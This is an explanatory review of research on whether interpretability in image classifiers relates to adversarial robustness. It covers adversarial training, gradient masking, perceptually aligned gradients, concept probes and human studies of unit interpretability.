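# Does concept-level interpretability predict or reduce adversarial vulnerability?

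## Adversarial vulnerability, interpretability and the claims that link them

An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers making up a picture and returns a label such as "container ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called its activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. These networks have two well-known faults. The first is that someone with access to the network can usually change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The second is that no one can easily tell from the weights or activations why the network gives the labels it does. Work on the first fault is called adversarial robustness, and work on the second is called interpretability.

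Many researchers suspect that adversarial vulnerability and poor interpretability have a common cause. People tell a dog from a ship by features such as ears, legs and hulls, so changes that leave those features intact don't fool them. A network that relied on the same features should also be hard to fool with such changes, and easier to understand. This argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

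### Attacks, budgets and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it correctly. The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the earliest known instances to 1988. In 2004, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters, and about a decade later they found the same weakness in deep image networks.

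The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change a test permits, measured by a stated norm, which combines all the pixel changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

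A perturbation budget is only a rough proxy for "no person would change their mind", as researchers acknowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers do not limit themselves to small norms. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones, though passing it does not guarantee robustness beyond the test.

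The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly increases the model's error. If a step exceeds the budget, the attack moves the input back within it before continuing.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

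min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss, a measure of error. The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer makes attacks on each batch of images against the current model, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and then makes new attacks for the next batch. The model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images as a result.

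Randomised smoothing adds random noise to copies of the input and returns the label the network gives them most often. From those votes, it computes an ℓ2 distance within which no change to the input can alter that label.

Researchers score defences by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that accuracy against every permitted change is NP-hard to compute, even for single-layer networks. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on it. A better attack may lower the figure, and attacks alone cannot show that it can go no lower. The *RobustBench* public leaderboard sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It scores models with AutoAttack, a sequence of four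 attacks, each run on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This is still common practice. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, takes its robust models from the leaderboard and describes AutoAttack as widely accepted.

A defence can also score well because of gradient masking, a defect in which the model's gradients mislead the attack. The model looks robust, but the harmful changes still exist and the attack fails to find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list symptoms of this defect. An attack that takes a single large step may work better than one that takes many small steps, or an attack without access to the model's internals may work better than one with access. The clearest symptom is that an attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them. Such an attack could replace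 the whole image, so any failure means that the attack is broken.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, and a single successful attack refutes that claim.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to give an account of how a change too faint to see can change a network's answer. For example, a colour picture 32 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "ship" if the total is above zero and "lorry" if it is below. In this example, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker changes each input by 0.03,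 just under 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To raise the score, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 to the score, but all 3,072 changes raise it, so together they add 3,072 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.92.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the changes are just as large but mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs: √3,072 is about 55, and 55 × 0.0003 is about 0.017. The coordinated change is enough to make the classifier label a lorry with a score of −0.5 as a ship. For random noise to do the same, its effect would have to be about thirty standard deviations from the average. The gap widens with the size of the picture. At 224 pixels square, a usual size for ImageNet, the coordinated change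 has about 390 times the typical effect of the random one.

Deep networks show the same contrast. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain that random noise must be very strong to fool a typical network, although a tiny worst-case change that fools it exists for virtually any input. It is less certain that the reason is the same. Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. But in experiments reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a picture and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region of a network, and the network's response bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic shows how faint changes can accumulate, but this is probably not the whole cause of the vulnerability in a deep network.

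The linear case also shows that a model can be "interpretable" in the sense that anyone can read its weights, without people being able to recognise what it responds to. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of attacked ones. The perturbation budget was far larger here, at 0.25, but the digits were still legible. The attack pattern consisted of the signs of the weights, and to a human eye it had no evident connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

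### Three meanings of interpretability

*Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an interpretation from interpretability. An interpretation is something a tool produces, such as a heat map over a picture. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, the degree to which people can understand how it reaches its answers. The two are easy to confuse. A few tools produce the same map even after a researcher has scrambled the model's weights, so their maps are not evidence about the model.

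Even as a property of models, interpretability has at least three meanings in the literature on robustness.

One claim concerns perceptually aligned gradients. The input gradient is the direction in input space that most quickly raises a model's score for a class. It has one value per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture, and in some networks that picture resembles the class. There is no agreed measure of this alignment. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) follow earlier work by changing an image substantially towards another class and checking whether features of that class appear.

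Another meaning of interpretability is that a model's internal features look right to people. A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it. To inspect one, researchers pick a single unit, or a direction through a layer's activations, gather or synthesise the images that activate it most, and ask what those images have in common. The answer is often unclear. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn that plausible descriptions of units often fail simple checks and that many units respond to several unrelated things. One suggested reason for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

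The third and most demanding meaning is named concepts that a person can check. A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped wing", tied to a unit, direction or output of a model. The usual tool for finding one is a linear concept probe. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with a small set of pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. They record the network's activations at one layer for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". They can then calculate how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move slightly in that direction.

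Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and reject concepts whose influence on the label is not consistent across runs. A successful probe of any kind shows that the activations carry information about a concept, such as stripes, but Räuker and colleagues stress that the network may not use that information.

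A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It doesn't need a predefined list of concepts. People look at what activates each direction and try to name it afterwards. A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. It first predicts those concepts, then predicts the label from them alone. A user can check an output such as "striped wing: yes" against the photograph.

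A model can have one of these three properties without the others. In a concept bottleneck model, the step from concepts to label may be fully interpretable, while the step from pixels to concepts is an ordinary network whose input gradients look like noise. A network with easily interpreted input gradients may also have almost no units that anyone can name. A finding about gradients therefore can't be assumed to hold for concepts without an experiment on concepts.

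### Four claims

The supposed link between interpretability and robustness divides into four claims:

(a) Robust models are more interpretable.

(b) Making a model more interpretable makes it more robust.

(c) The concepts found in a model predict which inputs will fool it.

(d) Concepts can expose an attack as it happens.

Claim (a) is nearly as old as adversarial training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become more localised and interpretable. Six years later, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still treated the claim as unconfirmed, writing "if this property were to be confirmed". Claim (b) also has supporters. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), a recent example, presents a training scheme that uses explanations to find and suppress spurious features. Räuker and colleagues list (a) and (b) as separate links. They add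 that interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which is close to (c), but they list nothing equivalent to (d).

Claim (b) is the converse of (a), so the two need different tests. Researchers can test (a) by examining the internals of models trained for robustness, but to test (b) they have to change a model's interpretability without robust training. Ganz and colleagues point out that if robust training is the only way to get recognisable gradients, then finding that the resulting model is robust is circular. Adversarial training might produce both traits without either causing the other. Li and colleagues suggest a more specific common factor, the input gradient, which attacks and gradient-based explanations both depend on. If that is the whole connection, it may tell us little about named concepts. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik,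 Sipper and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish robustness from agreement with human judgement, and want researchers to evaluate the two separately.

The shared gradient also causes a practical problem for (b). A method that reshapes input gradients to look better to people also changes the gradients that projected gradient descent follows. If the model then resists the attack, it may have become robust, or its gradients may no longer be useful for finding adversarial examples. Only adaptive attacks can distinguish these cases, so the strength of any evidence for (b) depends heavily on who attacked the model and how hard they tried.

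Claims (a) and (b) compare one model with another, while claim (c) compares inputs to the same model. Adversarial training could raise a model's robust accuracy from zero to 50 per cent without anyone being able to predict which half of the images it would still classify correctly under attack. Conversely, concepts might identify the vulnerable images very well in a model that remains vulnerable overall.

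In the linear model, an attacker can flip every image whose score lies within 0.92 of zero, and no others, so the score alone predicts which attacks will succeed, without using concepts. A deep network's outputs also indicate how close a decision was, though less exactly. A forecast of vulnerability based on concepts should therefore be judged by how much it improves on one based on those outputs.

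A detector under claim (d) receives a picture that someone may already have altered, whereas a forecast under (c) starts from the clean picture, before any attack. The detector looks for a mismatch between the label and the concept readings, such as the label "zebra" with no reading for stripes. It could work well even if the network itself is no less fragile. But an attacker who knows about the detector will search for a change that flips the label and keeps the concept readings plausible, so evidence for (d) has to come from attacks on the network and the detector together.

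Predicting vulnerability is different from reducing it. The owner of the linear model can tell from a picture's score of 0.3 that an attacker can flip its classification, but knowing this doesn't make the picture any harder to flip. A prediction needs a correlation that holds reliably on inputs that weren't used to build the predictor. It can be useful even if nobody knows why it works, for example for sending doubtful cases to a person. Showing a reduction requires changing the model and attacking it again with the same budget. An unexplained reduction is much more worrying than an unexplained prediction, because an adversary will look for whatever accident produced it.

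## Why robust models have gradients and features that people recognise

Claim (a), that robust models are more interpretable, began when researchers displayed the input gradients of image classifiers they had trained to resist attacks. They could make out objects in these gradients, whereas the gradients of ordinary classifiers looked like noise. Later studies found the same difference with several kinds of robust training, and theory now explains part of it. There is much less evidence that people understand a robust model's internal features any better than an ordinary model's.

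### The first comparisons

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a reduced version of ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". They computed the gradient of each network's loss with respect to every pixel value and displayed it as a picture, after only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, but the researchers recognised edges and other visible features of the object in the adversarially trained networks' gradients.

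They then ran projected gradient descent with a much larger budget than the one used in training, to make the changes easy to see. On a standard network, this produced a noisy copy of the original picture. On a robust network, the result often looked like an example of a different class. This is also some evidence against gradient masking. If following the gradient makes a picture of one animal look like another, attacks can use the gradient, and the network's robust accuracy is less likely to come from misleading gradients.

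In both comparisons, the researchers looked at the pictures and described what they saw, without measuring how recognisable the pictures were. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory".

A year later, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the activations of the last layer before the output, which they call the representation. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One experiment tried to recover a picture from its representation by starting with an unrelated source picture and adjusting the pixels until its representation came as close as possible to that of the target picture. With the standard network, the adjusted picture could still look like the source even when the representations matched almost exactly, whereas with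 the robust network it came to resemble the target. The robust network allowed this recovery even for photographs of classes missing from the training data.

For the paper's one quantitative plot on this point, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the picture could move from the source and measured how close its representation could get to the target's. The standard network's representation came close after small changes, while the robust network's came close only when the permitted change was much larger than the change allowed in training. They infer that, for a robust network, two pictures may need similar content to have similar representations. The plot supports only the narrower claim that the robust network's representation is hard to move. This robustness extends well beyond what training directly required, but the resemblance between the recovered picture and the target is still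 judged by eye.

In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues changed pictures to activate a single unit as strongly as possible. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. In the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting pictures, and even from random noise. The researchers could use such units to add "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph. They also found the same patterns in the test photographs that activated a unit most, which is valuable evidence because the optimisation did not produce those photographs.

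Researchers can get better-looking visualisations from a standard network by adding constraints, such as randomly shifting the image during the optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues object that these constraints make it hard to tell how much of the resulting image comes from the network. Even with the constraints, Engstrom and colleagues could not match the standard network's units to recognisable features.

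All of these robust networks had learned from attacked images, so the effect might have been specific to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing instead. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with added random noise, averaged its outputs over noisy copies of each input, and changed pictures to raise the averaged score for a chosen class. They allowed changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is enough to change every value in a 224 × 224 picture by about 26/255, over six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

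The changed pictures took on visible features of the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one. Pictures that Kaur and colleagues generated from random seeds also resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Networks smoothed with more noise are more robust and less accurate, and their gradients tended to produce a single whole object, whereas those of lightly smoothed networks scattered parts of the object across the picture. These are again judgements by eye.

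Some later work scored the recovered pictures numerically instead of judging them by eye. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the recovery experiment and measured how far each recovered picture was from its target in the features of another network, InceptionV3. Boychev concludes that the robust models' features are closer to those of real images. Such a score is repeatable, but InceptionV3 is itself an image classifier, and pictures with similar features in it may not look similar to a person.

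### Distance and alignment in a linear classifier

Nothing in adversarial training asks for attractive gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a simple case in which robustness produces a form of alignment by necessity. ("Saliency map" is a common name for an input gradient displayed as a picture.)

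Take a linear classifier whose score is the weighted sum of its inputs, written w · x, with no bias, meaning no constant added to that sum. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of exactly zero. The quickest way to change the score is to move the input along w. A step of length d in that direction changes the score by d × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. To reach the boundary, the step has to cancel the whole score, so the distance from x to the boundary is

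distance = |w · x| / ‖w‖

This is the size of the smallest ℓ2 change that can flip the label. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an input and its gradient as

alignment = |x · gradient| / ‖gradient‖

The gradient of a linear score is w, so the two formulas are the same. A larger distance to the boundary means the gradient points more nearly along the input.

For example, let the input be (3, 4), which has length 5. If the weights w are also (3, 4), the gradient points in the same direction as the input. The score is 9 + 16 = 25 and the length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 25/5 = 5, and an attacker would have to shrink the input to (0, 0). If the weights are instead (4, −2), the angle between the gradient and the input is about 80 degrees. The score is 12 − 8 = 4 and the length of w is √20, or about 4.47, so the distance is only about 0.89, and an attacker can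 reach the boundary by moving the input to (2.2, 4.4).

No choice of weights can do better than 5 for this input, because the alignment cannot exceed the input's length. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses similar geometry for classifiers with many classes, bounding the distance by the input's length plus an allowance for the bias terms.

This result is about how closely gradients align with the input, not how people perceive them. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, including the background, would align perfectly, while one that highlighted only a dog's ears and muzzle would align less well, even though it might help a person understand the decision better. The earlier experiments used a different measure, counting a gradient as recognisable if following it towards "cat" made a dog look like a cat. Such a gradient need not resemble the dog photograph.

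Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and its zero-valued pixels add nothing to x · gradient, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. Alignment also depends on the colour space and the scaling of pixel values, both of which can change without altering what a person sees.

Even in a linear model, adding a bias makes the alignment differ from the distance to the boundary. With weights (3, 4), a bias of −20 lowers the score of the input (3, 4) from 25 to 5 and its distance from the boundary from 5 to 1. The gradient does not change, so the alignment is still 5.

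Deep networks have many biases, and their gradients change with the input. To test how much of the relationship still holds, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a series of ImageNet networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce networks of different robustness, then ran three attacks on 1,000 images per network to estimate the images' distance to the decision boundary.

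On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance, whichever attack was used to estimate the distance. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. The results for individual images supported the theory less well. Within an MNIST network, images with greater alignment were generally further from the boundary, but within the ImageNet networks there was no visible correlation, so the alignment for a single photograph did not show whether it was easy to attack.

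The medians of alignment and distance can rise together even if the two show no relationship across individual images. In the ImageNet networks, the product of input and gradient was positive about as often as negative, so its typical absolute value measures how widely the values spread. That spread can grow from one network to the next without alignment and distance matching image by image.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak relationship to non-linearity. They split a network's score into a part that depends on the input through the gradient, as in the linear classifier, and a part that comes from the biases. On ImageNet, the first part's share of their bound on the distance rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. They conjecture that the gradient penalty made these networks more linear, which would strengthen the relationship between robustness and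 alignment as well as raising both. On MNIST, the biases became more important in the most robust networks, at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

### Robustness off the data manifold

The linear argument explains why a gradient might come to resemble the input, but not why following the gradient towards another class should make the image look like that class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for both, based on the difference between changes that produce another plausible photograph and changes that do not.

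Most combinations of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture look like static. Srinivas and colleagues assume that real pictures lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves a picture along this surface, while adding faint static moves it off. At each picture, a small change or a gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it.

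They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the model's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. So if little of the response comes from off-manifold noise, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. Suppose a gradient has a component of 1 along the manifold and 3 off it. The off-manifold share of its squared length is 9/10. If training cuts the off-manifold component from 3 to 1/3, that share falls to 1/10, and the gradient then consists mostly of changes that would turn one plausible picture into another.

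Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it removes the off-manifold part first because the rest of the training objective rewards sensitivity along the surface. To tell dogs from cats, the model has to respond to changes along the surface that turn one into the other, so reducing that response lowers accuracy. The training pictures all lie on the surface, so reducing the response to off-manifold changes has little or no effect on accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this for deep networks.

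The next step connects the gradient to what pictures of a class look like. Imagine an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable every picture is within each class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The term ∇ log p(x | i) is called the score of the data distribution, which is different from the score a classifier gives to a class. It points in the direction that most quickly makes the picture a more probable example of class i. The formula takes this direction and subtracts the average direction across all classes, weighted by how likely each class is. If the background has nothing to do with the class, it contributes equally to every term and cancels out. The resulting direction points towards the features that distinguish class i.

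Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide estimates of this score. If a robust classifier's gradient approximates the ideal classifier's, that would explain why following it can produce a crude picture of the class. The account also covers SmoothGrad, an older explanation tool that averages an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad pictures tend to be sharper than plain gradients, and Srinivas and colleagues point out that they are the gradients of a randomly smoothed model. The smoothing in Kaur and colleagues' experiment therefore both changed the classifier and cleaned up its gradient.

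Srinivas and colleagues tested this account by training CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to 128 dimensions and then reconstructs it. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. Stronger training reduced the off-manifold response, while the response along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold also began to fall, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The pattern was the same for all three methods.

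They measured perceptual alignment by comparing each network's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the score, using LPIPS, a measure of image similarity based on the activations of an older image classifier. Earlier work had found that LPIPS agrees well with human judgements. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to a moderate strength, then declined. On ImageNet, where they used existing robust networks, it rose with robustness. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they also trained excessively robust networks, for which both similarity and accuracy declined.

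So a more recognisable gradient doesn't always mean a more robust model. But "robust" in these experiments means that the output changes little when the input does, so a network that gave the same answer to every picture would be perfectly robust and useless as a classifier. The decline in alignment therefore doesn't establish that alignment falls while robust accuracy is still rising.

This measure also has limits. Srinivas and colleagues compare gradients with a diffusion model's score because nobody has access to the ideal classifier, and they did not have people rate the gradients. Ganz and colleagues note in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that a picture could change in countless directions to look more like a given class. A gradient might therefore be recognisable and still differ from the diffusion model's single reference.

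Srinivas and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on this reference. They placed the letter "A" above or below MNIST digits, where it carried no information about the label, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much greater for the adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training concentrates the gradient on the parts of a picture that matter for the label, at least in pictures designed to make those parts easy to separate.

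Researchers now use aligned gradients as a tool. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes a method for altering a picture until its label changes, to show people what would have made the difference. The method measures distances between pictures with adversarially trained networks, because changes that are small by this measure tend to be meaningful to people, whereas plain pixel distance favours brittle ones. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator towards a class. It justifies this choice with a 2021 result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, whereas adversarial training makes the loss depend on the gradients.

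That reason is only partly sound. Adding the same function of the input image to every class's raw score can change the gradients of those scores, but it leaves the differences between the scores, and therefore the class probabilities, unchanged. An attack on the usual loss follows those differences, so the added function affects neither the attack nor adversarial training. Adversarial training constrains only the gradient of one class's score relative to another's, so a picture made from a single raw score can still contain material that has no effect on the decision.

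### Clean pictures and the choice of norm

Some of the visual improvement may have a simpler cause. If the gradient stays roughly constant within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the most an attacker can add to a score is ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute values. In the linear classifier of ships and lorries, this maximum was 0.92. Training against these attacks tends to reduce the ℓ1 norm.

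Penalising the ℓ1 norm of a gradient tends to produce zeros, because reducing an entry from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum by as much as reducing another from 1.00 to 0.99. A penalty on squared values would fall by only 0.0001 for the first reduction and about 0.02 for the second, so it would do little to eliminate small entries. A gradient with many zeros, displayed as an image, has a few bright regions on a blank background.

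Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this intuition for networks with a single hidden layer. They studied a training problem that is exactly equivalent to adversarial training for certain losses and loosely equivalent for others. As the number of examples and hidden units grows, and the allowed perturbation shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the best possible accuracy. If several classifiers share that accuracy, the networks approach one with the lowest combination of average gradient norm and complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the relevant norm is ℓ1. Consistent with the theory, adversarial training in their experiments with practical networks lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser.

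The theorem covers simple networks and vanishing budgets, so it is only suggestive for a deep network trained at 8/255. It still gives a reason for caution about the pictures, because the mechanism does not depend on features that people use. A map with a few bright pixels is easier to look at than a noisy one, whichever pixels are bright. But sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable features with ℓ2 budgets, which do not create this preference for zeros.

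A sparser saliency map may also be a less dependable explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. The researchers measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when importance is evenly spread and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index for plain gradients from 0.49 to 0.68. It also made the maps more stable when the researchers added random noise to the input.

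Their other test compared changes in the map with changes in the model's output. If the output barely changes, a good explanation should barely change either. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets. The instability score, for which lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The increases were modest but consistent, and they also appeared with a second way of computing the maps.

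Bhusal and colleagues then added a blurring step to an early layer during adversarial training, which recovered some of the lost stability and kept most of the sparsity. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from these blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. The blurring changed robust accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on any dataset. If the blurring caused the higher ratings, then people's approval of a gradient map can rise while robustness hardly changes. Trustworthiness ratings also measure people's opinions of a map, not whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour.

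### Can people predict what the units respond to?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers would need a rigorous definition of human alignment to settle whether robust networks are closer to human vision. For internal features, it is easier to test the narrower question of whether a person can predict how a unit will respond to a new picture after seeing examples of what activates it.

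Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, studied this question with more than 1,900 online participants. They tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine vision models, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either real photographs or synthetic images generated by following the unit's gradient. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. About thirty people judged each unit.

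With synthetic reference images, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also did significantly better on it than on every other model in the study except GoogLeNet, an older network that researchers had originally used to refine the method for generating such images. This controlled comparison supports what Engstrom and colleagues had reported from looking at visualisations.

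The advantage largely disappeared with real photographs. People scored about 80 per cent on all the models, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Real photographs also helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the robust network. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither model size, architecture nor training scheme made the units more interpretable.

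The difference between the two conditions suggests that robust training mainly improves the synthetic images. These images depend on the network's gradients, and in an ordinary network, following the gradient tends to produce an adversarial pattern that people learn little from. Robust training removes many of the directions that lead to such patterns, so the image better shows what the unit responds to. Real photographs don't depend on gradients, so if robust training had made the units themselves much more understandable, people should have done clearly better with photographs too.

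The experiment tested only one robust network, and the task was easy because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses across all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. They ran that harder version on the ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained with picture captions, but not on the robust one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robust network's units are easier to predict across their normal range. It also treats each unit as a candidate feature. If networks store features as directions across many units, a robust network could have clearer features than an ordinary one, and this test could miss the difference.

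## Whether training for recognisable gradients makes a model robust

Claim (b), applied to gradients, is that training a network to have recognisable gradients should make it harder to attack. Several groups have tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewards some form of interpretability, then attacking the trained network.

Such an experiment supports claim (b) only if the added term made the network more interpretable, robust accuracy rose, and nothing else the term did can explain the rise. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a term that changes how gradients look may also shrink them, make the network's output vary more smoothly, or cause gradient masking. If the gradients used as examples come from a robust network, training may just copy that network's robustness.

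### Smaller gradients

In 2017, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) reports that these networks resisted several early attacks and had gradient maps that looked more interpretable.

A gradient with a smaller ℓ1 norm limits how much a small ℓ∞ attack can add to the loss, whether or not the gradient is recognisable. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the gradients of all the class scores together. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network, needed changes nearly three times as large against their network as against an adversarially trained one. Results from a single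 attack are weak evidence of robustness, but they make smaller gradients an obvious alternative explanation for any success of claim (b).

### Copying a robust network's gradients

Noack and colleagues trained networks to match a target picture for each training image. If J(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score and I(x) is the target, their loss is

average over (x, y) of [ L(x, y) − λ₁ cos(J(x), I(x)) + λ₂ ‖J(x)‖ ]

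The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two λs set the strengths of the added terms.

The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues cleaned up its gradients with SmoothGrad and set the small values to zero. The method therefore needs a robust network to begin with, and they say they don't intend it as a practical defence. The last term also penalises gradient size directly. Two of the rival explanations are built into the method, so the result depends on the controls.

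Noack and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that had about 85 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The network trained on the robust targets kept 14.25 per cent accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 1.87 per cent with the pixels of those targets scrambled, 1.84 per cent with SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network, and 2.51 per cent with only a penalty on gradient size, so the content of the targets evidently mattered here.

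Whether the targets were intact mattered less on MNIST. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, an ordinary network kept 9 per cent accuracy, one trained on scrambled targets kept 54 per cent, and one trained on intact targets kept 67 per cent. Scrambled targets therefore gave more than three-quarters of the gain that intact ones did. But when the researchers scrambled the targets gradually, robust accuracy fell even as the gradients became smaller. If robustness depended only on gradient size, accuracy would have risen.

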